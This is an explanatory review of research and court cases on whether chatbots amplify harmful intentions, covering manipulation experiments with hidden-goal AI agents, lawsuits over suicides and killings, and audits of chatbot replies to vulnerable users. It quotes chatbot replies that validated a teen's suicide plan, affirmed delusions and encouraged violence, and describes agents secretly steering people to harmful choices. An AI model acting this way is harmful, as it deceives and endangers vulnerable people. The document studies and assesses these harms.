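Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested manipulation, which is more hostile than agreement. Their 233 participants played a person with three problems. About half had purchases to make, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest had emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and a critical employer). Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the good option was to cope actively,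 and the others were to disengage, vent or blame oneself.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to steer the person to one particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows the percentage of decisions that shifted in each direction.

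| Agent | Purchases: to a harmful option | Purchases: to the good option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so some of these people were already making a poor choice. Even so, manipulation more than tripled harmful shifts on the emotional problems. Giving the agent a list of tactics made no significant difference. The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. On the emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies associated its chosen option with good feelings, and only 5.1% used guilt. Among people who discussed emotional problems, fewer than one in ten in either manipulated group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

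Blaming oneself or withdrawing from others is closer to self-harm than a bad purchase is, but the participants were choosing for an imaginary person. The agents were also meant to change people's preferences, so the trial is better evidence about persuasion than about amplification. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness. Participants with lower self-esteem had more harmful shifts on purchases, but not on emotional problems. This is weak evidence, because only two of the 54 coefficients for participants' characteristics and circumstances were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

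Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring amplification by counting people whose existing opinions grew stronger separately from those who changed sides. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, was told to use manipulative tactics. Others read cards that were also one-sided.

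Both versions strengthened existing opinions about policies and investments more often than the cards did, but the version without manipulative instructions strengthened opinions about supplements less often than the cards. In the policy studies, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other, but was no more effective. A safety test that counted only manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of a chatbot's influence.

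These studies also measured actions. The chatbots made people more willing to sign a petition on a policy and to stake a small bonus on their investment plan, but had no significant effect on what people did about supplements. Signing a petition is more of a commitment than giving a rating on a scale, but a person has far more to overcome before hurting someone. The studies mainly compared topics and countries, so they give little indication of how people in distress would respond.

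Most of these effects might fade. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, whose beliefs the researchers measured immediately afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a lasting change of mind from "transient compliance". Psychologists have the same difficulty with suggestibility scores.

People can also resist manipulation better when it is pointed out to them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards a belief promoted by a chatbot, but only 3.3 points when the interface exposed the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, telling people that an AI had written the reply did not protect them. Knowing the source of a message may help less than seeing what is wrong with it. It is uncertain whether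 notices about manipulation would work against a chatbot that simply agrees with users, since they may not want to be protected from agreement. In the companion study to the three-week trial, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### Chatbots that helped

The neutral agent in Sabour and colleagues' trial shows that a chatbot can also improve decisions. People who discussed emotional problems with it were more than twice as likely to move to the good option as to a harmful one. For purchases, the two shifts were almost equally likely. Every participant talked to an agent, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the problem again.

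Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later experiments found that a chatbot could also persuade people to believe them, so the benefit depends on what the chatbot argues for. If someone is angry because of a false belief about another person, a similar conversation might remove their reason for revenge. It would do less for someone whose grievance was justified. The conspiracy research did not measure intentions to harm anyone.

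The most relevant evidence of benefit comes from therapy. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) describes the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that used generative AI (Heinz and colleagues, 2025). The chatbot showed promising effects on symptoms, and people formed a working relationship with it comparable to one with a human therapist. The warmth and trust that might make a sycophantic chatbot more dangerous may also help a well-designed one treat people.

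Bockting and colleagues caution that research on generative chatbots for mental health has mostly used small samples and short follow-ups. The evidence is better for apps and for older chatbots that choose from prewritten replies, and these tools can treat common disorders effectively. A chatbot limited to prewritten replies can't elaborate on a user's anger in words its designers didn't write. But people often lose interest in these apps and older chatbots, and without human guidance as many as 96% may stop using them.

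Symptoms can ease without harmful intentions weakening, though for some people the two probably go together. The therapy trial treated people with mental health symptoms, whom Sabour and colleagues had to exclude. But clinicians reviewed every message for safety, so the results can't simply be applied to a general-purpose chatbot that a distressed person uses alone.

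## What do the cases that reached the courts show?

Court cases involve people who seriously harmed themselves or someone else, or set out to do so, and whom experimenters have to leave out of their studies. The court files also contain real conversations, some spanning weeks or months. But not everything in the files is equally reliable. A judge who has heard evidence from both sides can make findings of fact, whereas a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, contains only what the plaintiffs hope to prove.

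The most detailed findings come from an English case. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, masked and carrying a loaded crossbow, told a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the Sovereign, so there was no trial, but the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out that evidence and the judge's conclusions.

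### What Chail told the chatbot

Chail told a psychiatrist that he had visited Amritsar in 2018 and been angry about the massacre there in 1919, when troops under British command fired on a crowd of Indians. Early in 2021 he came up with a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre. Between February and April he applied to several branches of the armed forces and to the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. None of the applications led to a job. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

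He joined Replika on 2 December, more than three weeks after buying the weapon, and created a companion called Sarai. *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, 2023) reports that he and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages. The table shows the exchanges most relevant to his plan.

| December 2021 | Chail | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Asked if it still loved him, knowing he was an assassin | "Absolutely I do" |
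| 11th | Said he would probably die achieving his purpose | Wanted to prevent that, and said his purpose was to live |
| 13th | Asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure | Did not think so |
| 17th | Said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | The judge's remarks give no reply |
| 22nd | Asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned | Reassured him that this would be all right |
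| 24th | Said that he would die the next day | Would never let that happen, but agreed they would be united in death |

On the 22nd Chail also booked a train ticket to Windsor, and he travelled there the next day. Early on Christmas morning he climbed into the castle grounds, where he eventually walked up to the officer and surrendered.

Two months later he told police that he had given himself up because he remembered that "earlier in the month she told me my purpose is to live", and realised that he was not a killer.

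### What the psychiatrists and the judge concluded

Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had each been in charge of Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought that he was autistic and had been psychotic at the time of the offences. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, disagreed on both points.

Much of the dispute about psychosis concerned four figures, three men and a woman, whom Chail said he had seen and heard since childhood and thought of as angels. He came to identify the woman with Sarai. Blackwood thought the figures were a lonely young man's fantasies, which Chail could control and knew were unreal. He also noted that Chail had asked the chatbot whether it loved him only because of its programming. It told him that it was "a robot through and through", then said the next day that their love was real. Hafferty answered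 that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way but did not accept the results, since he still believed he would join Sarai after death.

Hilliard largely agreed with Hafferty. He found that Chail had begun to lose touch with reality in September at the earliest and was psychotic by 25 December. He also thought it reasonable to conclude that Chail was autistic. On that question he gave more weight to the Broadmoor doctors than to Blackwood, because they had known Chail for months and Blackwood had interviewed him for about four hours. Autism mattered mainly because it could have predisposed Chail to a psychotic episode.

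The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's illness, but both thought the chatbot's replies might have mattered. Brown thought that Chail, being lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Their agreement is some evidence that the replies had an effect, but both gave their opinions cautiously and neither could test them.

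Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen was "not itself a product of mental illness", because Chail had conceived it before he became psychotic. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, with a further five years on licence, and ordered that Chail stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed. The judge reduced the sentence for mental disorder and the guilty plea, and slightly for Chail's age, remorse and clean record. He did not reduce it for the chatbot's influence, or find that the chatbot had strengthened Chail's intention. The only effect he attributed to the chatbot's words was that Chail remembered them and abandoned the plan.

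### Did the chatbot amplify Chail's intention?

Chail had an intention, a target and a weapon before he opened the app, so the chatbot cannot have originated the plan. Its replies could still have amplified his intention.

The most obvious evidence for this is the chatbot's reassurance on 22 December, which validated part of Chail's plan. Singleton and colleagues go further than the judge and report that the chatbot encouraged him to carry out the attack. But it isn't clear that the reassurance changed what he did. He had asked about acting early but then acted on Christmas Day, and his search in September suggests he may have had that date in mind all along.

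The chatbot may have had more influence on how Chail felt about dying. Fear of death is a strong reason not to attack a guarded palace, but Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation, and on the 24th the chatbot agreed that this would happen. Even if it did not persuade him that the Queen deserved to die, it could have strengthened his intention by making him less afraid of dying. Depression may have had the same effect, as Hilliard found that it had left Chail calmer about his possible death than he might otherwise have been.

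It is also possible that he would have gone to Windsor anyway. In a journal he tried to send to his sister that morning, he wrote that he didn't think much could have stopped him, but he may have rewritten parts of it later. Hafferty thought he might have done so to make it look as if he had always intended an act of revenge. Chail also said the imagined figures had encouraged him. Since he believed the chatbot and the woman's voice were the same person, some of the encouragement he attributed to Sarai may not have come from the app.

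Chail's explanation for surrendering suggests that the chatbot's words could influence him, since it had told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. But he read that message two weeks before the attack and kept preparing. He also gave the explanation to police while under investigation, when he had a reason to present himself well, although the judge accepted it. In the exchanges Hilliard describes, the chatbot objected to Chail's death but never to the Queen's. Nobody can know whether he would have stopped sooner if it had repeatedly objected to both.

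Nobody seems to have measured how suggestible Chail was. The only psychological tests that Hilliard mentions were for autism. A Gudjonsson suggestibility score might not have explained much anyway, because Chail supplied the premise himself when he told the chatbot that he was an assassin. The chatbot came closest to asking a leading question on 11 December, when it later asked what would happen once he achieved his purpose. The question assumed that he would succeed, and he accepted the assumption by replying that he would probably die, but it added little to what he had already said. A test at Broadmoor, after weeks of treatment, might also have missed how he would have responded in December, alone at night with the app.

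### A teenager's suicide

The later cases described here are civil lawsuits, and the accounts of the conversations come from the plaintiffs. The most detailed complaint concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn.

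In December, they allege, he wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life if things went terribly wrong. The chatbot replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In March he said that he had prepared to kill himself many times but never gone through with it. The chatbot told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

Later that month, after further attempts, he told the chatbot nobody else knew about them. He wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". On 7 April, he explained why he had chosen a particular day to die, and the chatbot's reply began, "That makes complete sense." Three days later, he worried that his parents would blame themselves. According to the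 complaint, the chatbot told him he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. His parents also accuse it of giving him practical information about methods, which is assistance as well as possible amplification.

If these excerpts are accurate and representative, the chatbot moved from validating a feeling in December to validating a plan in April. The request to leave no sign was arguably the most dangerous reply, because it discouraged him from doing something that might have led a person to intervene. Yet the reply about hesitation gave weight to his doubts. A chatbot that was only matching his mood could have produced both replies.

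According to the parents' lawyers, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December and more than 20 a week by April. The difference in mentions is less revealing than it seems, because a chatbot's replies are often much longer than a user's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The rise in flagged messages shows that the conversations became more alarming, but not whether the replies made Adam worse or he was getting worse for other reasons.

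OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statement to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored (Insurance Journal, 2025).

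Adam's parents don't dispute that his suicidal thoughts began early, and their complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it very unlikely that ChatGPT started these thoughts, but it is no evidence against amplification, which by definition requires that the person already has such thoughts. His long history might have made him more vulnerable to ChatGPT's replies, or it might have meant that he was at high risk whatever ChatGPT wrote.

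The referrals don't settle the matter either. The parents accept that ChatGPT often suggested getting help, but object that it then continued the conversation. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and call a plan understandable in another. To judge the overall effect, one would need to read the messages around each referral and see whether Adam acted on any of the referrals.

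OpenAI's filing also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, responded that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". This dispute is about responsibility. Breaking the terms of use might weaken a legal claim, but it would not affect whether the replies strengthened Adam's intention.

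In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge ordered that this case be coordinated with other claims against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation representing some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### A killing, an alleged murder plan and a stalker

The coordinated cases include one brought on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his printer was spying on him, that his mother was watching him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. It allegedly told him that people were targeting him because of his divine powers, and that they were "terrified of what happens if you succeed". The suit claims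 that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional.

The publicly available chats show no specific conversation about the man killing his mother or himself. If the rest are similar, ChatGPT could have strengthened a false belief that gave him a motive without ever discussing violence. A person who thinks his mother is poisoning him may see attacking her as self-defence, so he could need much less encouragement than someone who merely resents her. But it is hard to claim that the chatbot amplified a harmful intention, because the public chats don't show when he formed one.

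OpenAI responded to the coordinated cases as a group in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), asking people to reserve judgement and saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This is a fair warning about any complaint, though one would also expect it from a defendant.

James Gates, a North Carolina man, made a different allegation when he sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026, claiming that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him as their marriage broke down. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, she had used the chatbot for work and household questions before asking it about the marriage. The suit describes ChatGPT as an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her growing suspicion that he was spying on her and meant to leave her with nothing.

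Gates alleges that she then asked about a poison, saying her husband might use it on her. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot reportedly told her, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason". According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit also alleges that the chatbot created a "personalized plan" for the murder.

In the reported reply, the chatbot praised her question and accepted her stated motive without evidence. The effect depends on what she intended, which no court has established. If she really feared being poisoned, there may have been no harmful intention to amplify. If she had already decided to kill him and invented the fear to get an answer, the chatbot gave her practical help, but praising a motive she didn't have may not have made her more determined. The claim of amplification is strongest for the earlier conversations about the marriage,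 if her suspicions grew there and led her to decide to kill him.

Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder and food contamination in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement. The suit was a month old as of early December 2026.

In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over alleged harassment by her former boyfriend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he allegedly sent to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She argues that he could not otherwise have written such authoritative-looking documents so quickly or in such numbers. This argument is about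 the help he received, and it could be true even if the chatbot did not strengthen his intention. But a professional-looking report that confirmed his view of her might also have made him surer of it.

None of these lawsuits concerns an attack on strangers, such as the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In these lawsuits and in Chail's case, the chatbot's replies might have strengthened an intention in different ways. Chail's chatbot may have made death less frightening, Adam Raine's allegedly treated his plan as reasonable, and Soelberg's allegedly affirmed his belief that he had enemies.

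### Why a verdict might not answer the question

A court has to decide whether a company is legally liable, which is a different question from whether its chatbot amplified a user's intention. According to Daily Pioneer, AI companies have argued in pending cases that chatbot output is protected speech and falls outside product liability law. If a judge accepted either argument, a company could win even if its chatbot had made a user more determined to die. A settlement might also leave undecided whether the chatbot was a cause.

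Early rulings for plaintiffs are just as easy to misread. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a suit against Character.AI over similar allegations, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling doesn't mean that the judge believed them.

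The parties also choose which messages the public sees. Lawyers for the family of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide, open Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) with "Trying Again Together", the title GPT-4o allegedly gave her chats about suicide. The title doesn't show what the replies said or how she responded. The Raine complaint uses a bracketed note in place of one reply in which ChatGPT initially resisted a request and provided crisis resources, but quotes the reply in which ChatGPT gave in. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the Raine family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, but its own figure of more than 100 referrals is also selective.

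Complete transcripts would correct some of this, but they are often missing or sealed. OpenAI submitted Adam's chats to the court under seal, and reported in December 2025 that his family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Users can also delete conversations. Gates claims to have found a handwritten note with instructions to "clear all convos". Even in Chail's case, where the prosecution had the messages, Hilliard's remarks cover exchanges from only about ten dates and mostly paraphrase them.

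Even a full transcript wouldn't include what the person was thinking, or what happened when they put down the phone. And cases reach court only if someone was badly hurt or came close to it, and somebody then discovered the chats. Adam's parents say they would never have known about ChatGPT's role if they had not searched his devices. Other families may not have looked. The courts also don't hear from people whom a chatbot talked out of an attempt, since they have no reason to sue. So the number of lawsuits can't show how often chatbots amplify harmful intentions, and it could make the problem seem either more or less common than it is.

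The cases also involve particular products, and a newer chatbot might respond better or worse to the same messages. Chail used a companion app in 2021, and many of the later suits concern GPT-4o, which Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* describes as retired.

The most serious gap in the evidence from court cases is the lack of a comparison group. OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 implies that about a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Most of them do not appear in any lawsuit, and nobody knows how many received replies like those in the Raine complaint.

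Suppose 9 out of 10 users in the lawsuits had received a reply that validated a harmful plan. Whether this would be strong evidence against the chatbots depends on how many equally distressed users who came to no harm had also received such replies. If 9 out of 10 had, the replies wouldn't distinguish the two groups. If only 3 out of 10 had, the odds of having received one would be 21 times higher among the harmed users (9 to 1, compared with 3 to 7).

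Even a difference that large could be misleading, because people who are closer to acting may write darker messages and so get worse replies. Researchers would have to compare users who were in a similar state before the replies began to differ. The 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied can't provide that comparison either, since all of them reported that chatbots had harmed them.

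## Which patterns of dialogue go with escalation?

Court files mostly contain messages that lawyers chose. To find out which patterns recur as conversations get worse, researchers need to examine whole conversations, preferably many of them. Two studies published in 2026 did this. One examined the chat logs of people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and the other had a language model play vulnerable users in hundreds of test conversations. The logs show what happened to real people. Researchers can't rerun those conversations with different replies, as they can with simulated ones, but a simulation can't show what the same replies would do to a person.

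Both studies mostly measured the chatbots' behaviour. Replies can become more worrying over a conversation while the user's intention stays the same, so escalating replies are only indirect evidence that the chatbot amplified it.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore and colleagues collected some logs from users they recruited through a survey and others from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Three users account for more than half of the messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

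The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is conscious. There were too many messages for people to read, so Gemini 3 Flash read each one along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fit. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but those concerning harm required at least 9.

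Members of the team checked a sample of 560 judgements by hand, without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. It applied a code in 299 cases, and the raters agreed in only 183. Its reliability varied greatly between codes (see the last column of the table). The rates are averages across the 19 users, so the heaviest users don't dominate them.

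| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Human raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
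| Explained away counter-evidence | 2.7% | No cases in the sample |

The rate for sentience is therefore fairly reliable, but the rate for grand significance could be much too high. For sycophancy as a whole, the preprint gives a rate of more than 80% of chatbot messages in its introduction but more than 70% in its main figure. The lower rate, which the summary of the published version also gives, is the better estimate.

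These rates do not show which behaviours did harm, because the study has no unharmed users for comparison and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions.

The order of the messages is more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. The chatbots seem to have gone along with the romance and then made it more believable by presenting themselves as sentient. But many of these conversations were probably already romantic on both sides, so the figures don't show whether the user or the chatbot started the romance.

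Romantic messages also went with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation and found that those expressing romantic interest were followed by more than twice as many messages as those that didn't. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

Such messages may keep people talking. Alternatively, people who were already attached to the chatbot may have talked longer and drawn more of these messages from it, or long conversations may leave more time for romance. The analysis did not adjust for how long each user usually talked, so a few people with very long romantic conversations could account for much of the link. Conversations can also run long without escalating.

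### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because these messages were so sensitive, two of the researchers read every one the model identified as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The next table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within three messages. A chatbot could respond in more than one way, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

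| The chatbot's response | After a suicidal message | After a violent message |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One sentence in the preprint gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence. This is probably the discouragement rate, copied by mistake, because the preprint's figure and the summary of the published version both give 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement.

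Even so, the 33.3% figure is uncertain, because the researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to classify the replies. In the hand-checked sample, raters agreed with the model on only 3 of the 10 replies it had classified as facilitating violence and 3 of the 10 it had classified as discouraging it. One of the disputed replies was about a button with a safety lock in what seems to have been a science-fiction scenario. The model may have done better on replies that came straight after a threat, where encouragement is more likely to be real, but nobody has reported checking this.

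Also, only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. Futurism reports that Moore called these conversations "edge cases" among the users, though "obviously concerning". The percentages describe how chatbots responded to a few people in severe delusional episodes, so it would be a mistake to apply them to everyone who mentions violence to a chatbot.

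One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed that they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him. The reply arguably postponed the violence, but it validated both his belief and his plan, and it presented revenge as something the couple would do together. He had already said that he would find a way to kill them, so the chatbot can't have originated his intention, but it may well have amplified it.

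The codes can't show whether amplification occurred, because the code for violent messages covers threats, plans and desires alike. A user could move from ideation to a firm intention without any change in the coding. To detect amplification, someone would have to rate how determined the user sounded in each message, then check whether determination rose after particular kinds of reply.

### Thirty simulated users

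In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the user, which cannot be done with collected chat logs. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims to make 30 simulated users. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted up to ten turns but could end sooner if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

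Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm or violence, so any failures had to come from subtler conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, and Sonnet 4.5 rated each turn. The table shows which users' conversations led to the most concerning behaviour.

| | Most concerning | Intermediate | Least concerning |
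|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Psychosis, mania | Depression, insecure attachment | Obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Aim | Glorifying extreme states, relying on the chatbot emotionally, getting permission or help for risky actions | Having beliefs confirmed, playing down symptoms | Seeking reassurance |

The chatbots' replies also depended on how a user's illness combined with their approach to the conversation. Chatbots generally replied safely to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. When depressed users romanticised their distress, chatbots did more to enable self-harm. A safeguard that checked only for signs of a particular illness would miss much of this risk. Clinical records are better evidence of whether real patients differ in the same way.

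As a control, the researchers simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better. The chatbots saw only the users' messages, and the healthy user presumably wrote different ones, so the comparison shows that chatbots respond worse to the kinds of things vulnerable people write. It can't show whether vulnerable people are easier to influence, because it doesn't measure how much a given reply would affect either person.

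Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02, close to the minimum). GPT-5 was second at 3.02, and Grok 4 was the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok models.

Sonnet 4.5 probably did perform best, but the main test may have exaggerated its lead because Claude models played the users and judged the replies. When the researchers retested it with GPT-5 in both roles, its average score rose to 1.9, which is still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test. In another check, judges gave their own model's replies lower scores than other judges did.

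### How the simulated conversations got worse

The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on. For this analysis, the judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise can't be due to earlier exchanges influencing its ratings. Scores rose most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. They also rose earlier and more sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorified an extreme state.

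But the simulated users had instructions to plan messages likely to draw out a failure, so some of the rise must come from users pushing harder when a gentle approach did not work. A real person in a crisis may do something similar without meaning to, by repeating a question until the answer feels right, but no one has measured how similar the two behaviors are.

The researchers used a clustering method to sort the conversations by the shape of this rise, and settled on four groups:

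- In low-risk conversations, concern hardly rose at all.
- In gradual escalation, it built up over many turns.
- In early escalation, it appeared soon after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, it rose and then fell.

The four groups are convenient descriptions rather than natural types. Four groups scored 0.32 on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate (maximum 1), barely higher than three or five. The recovery group is still useful because it shows that a chatbot can behave badly for a few turns and then improve, so a reader who stopped at the worst message would misjudge the conversation.

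### Rewriting one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment on the conversations. They searched each one for the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern and was followed by at least one more turn. They found such a reply in 482 of the 720 conversations with the eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two such conversations and was set aside. So about two-thirds of the 720 conversations went badly wrong at some point, though the users were trying to make that happen.

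The researchers first replaced the user's message just before the bad reply with a calmer one and had the chatbot answer again. The new answers were much less concerning. Next, the researchers kept the user's original message, replaced the bad reply with a safer one, and continued both the original and revised conversations for five more turns. The chatbot's later replies scored an estimated 0.41 points lower in the revised version, and the difference did not fade significantly over the five turns.

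This is some of the best evidence that a single reply can change the course of a conversation. Each pair of conversations was identical up to the rewritten message, so the difference can't be explained by an illness that was getting worse anyway, as a similar pattern in real logs might be. The result also fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots' earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones.

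The effect was small, less than half a point on a ten-point scale, but it came from a single message. A chatbot that replied more safely every time might do considerably better. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's replies took account of a running score for delusional language in the user's messages, such language increased much more slowly. The rewriting experiment can't show whether a person would have become less determined, because the researchers scored only the chatbot.

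### How realistic are simulated users?

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges sampled from the 810 conversations. They gave the users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and considered only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. They also rated how concerning the replies were. These ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at 0.41 with one another. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor would have been, partly because the doctors disagreed so much among themselves.

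However, each doctor saw only single exchanges, and a message can sound natural on its own even when the whole conversation could not have happened. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives an example. After ChatGPT-5 had urged a simulated user several times to seek help, the user said they were calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then at the hospital, apparently chatting in real time throughout. The chatbot responded positively. A real person might have stopped typing or never made the call.

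That study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns and compared the ordinary ChatGPT interface with the programming interface that researchers usually test. The ordinary interface adds standing instructions, safety systems and sometimes memories of earlier chats. Weilnhammer and colleagues used the programming interface, so their scores may be too high or too low for the products people use. The conversations in both studies were also much shorter than those in Moore and colleagues' logs, where some ran to thousands of messages.

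### Newer models in real conversations

*DelusionEval* tests new models without simulated users. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. For each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour being tested. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

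| Behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribes grand significance | 81.8 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Claims a unique connection | 50.6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Explains away counter-evidence | 22.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
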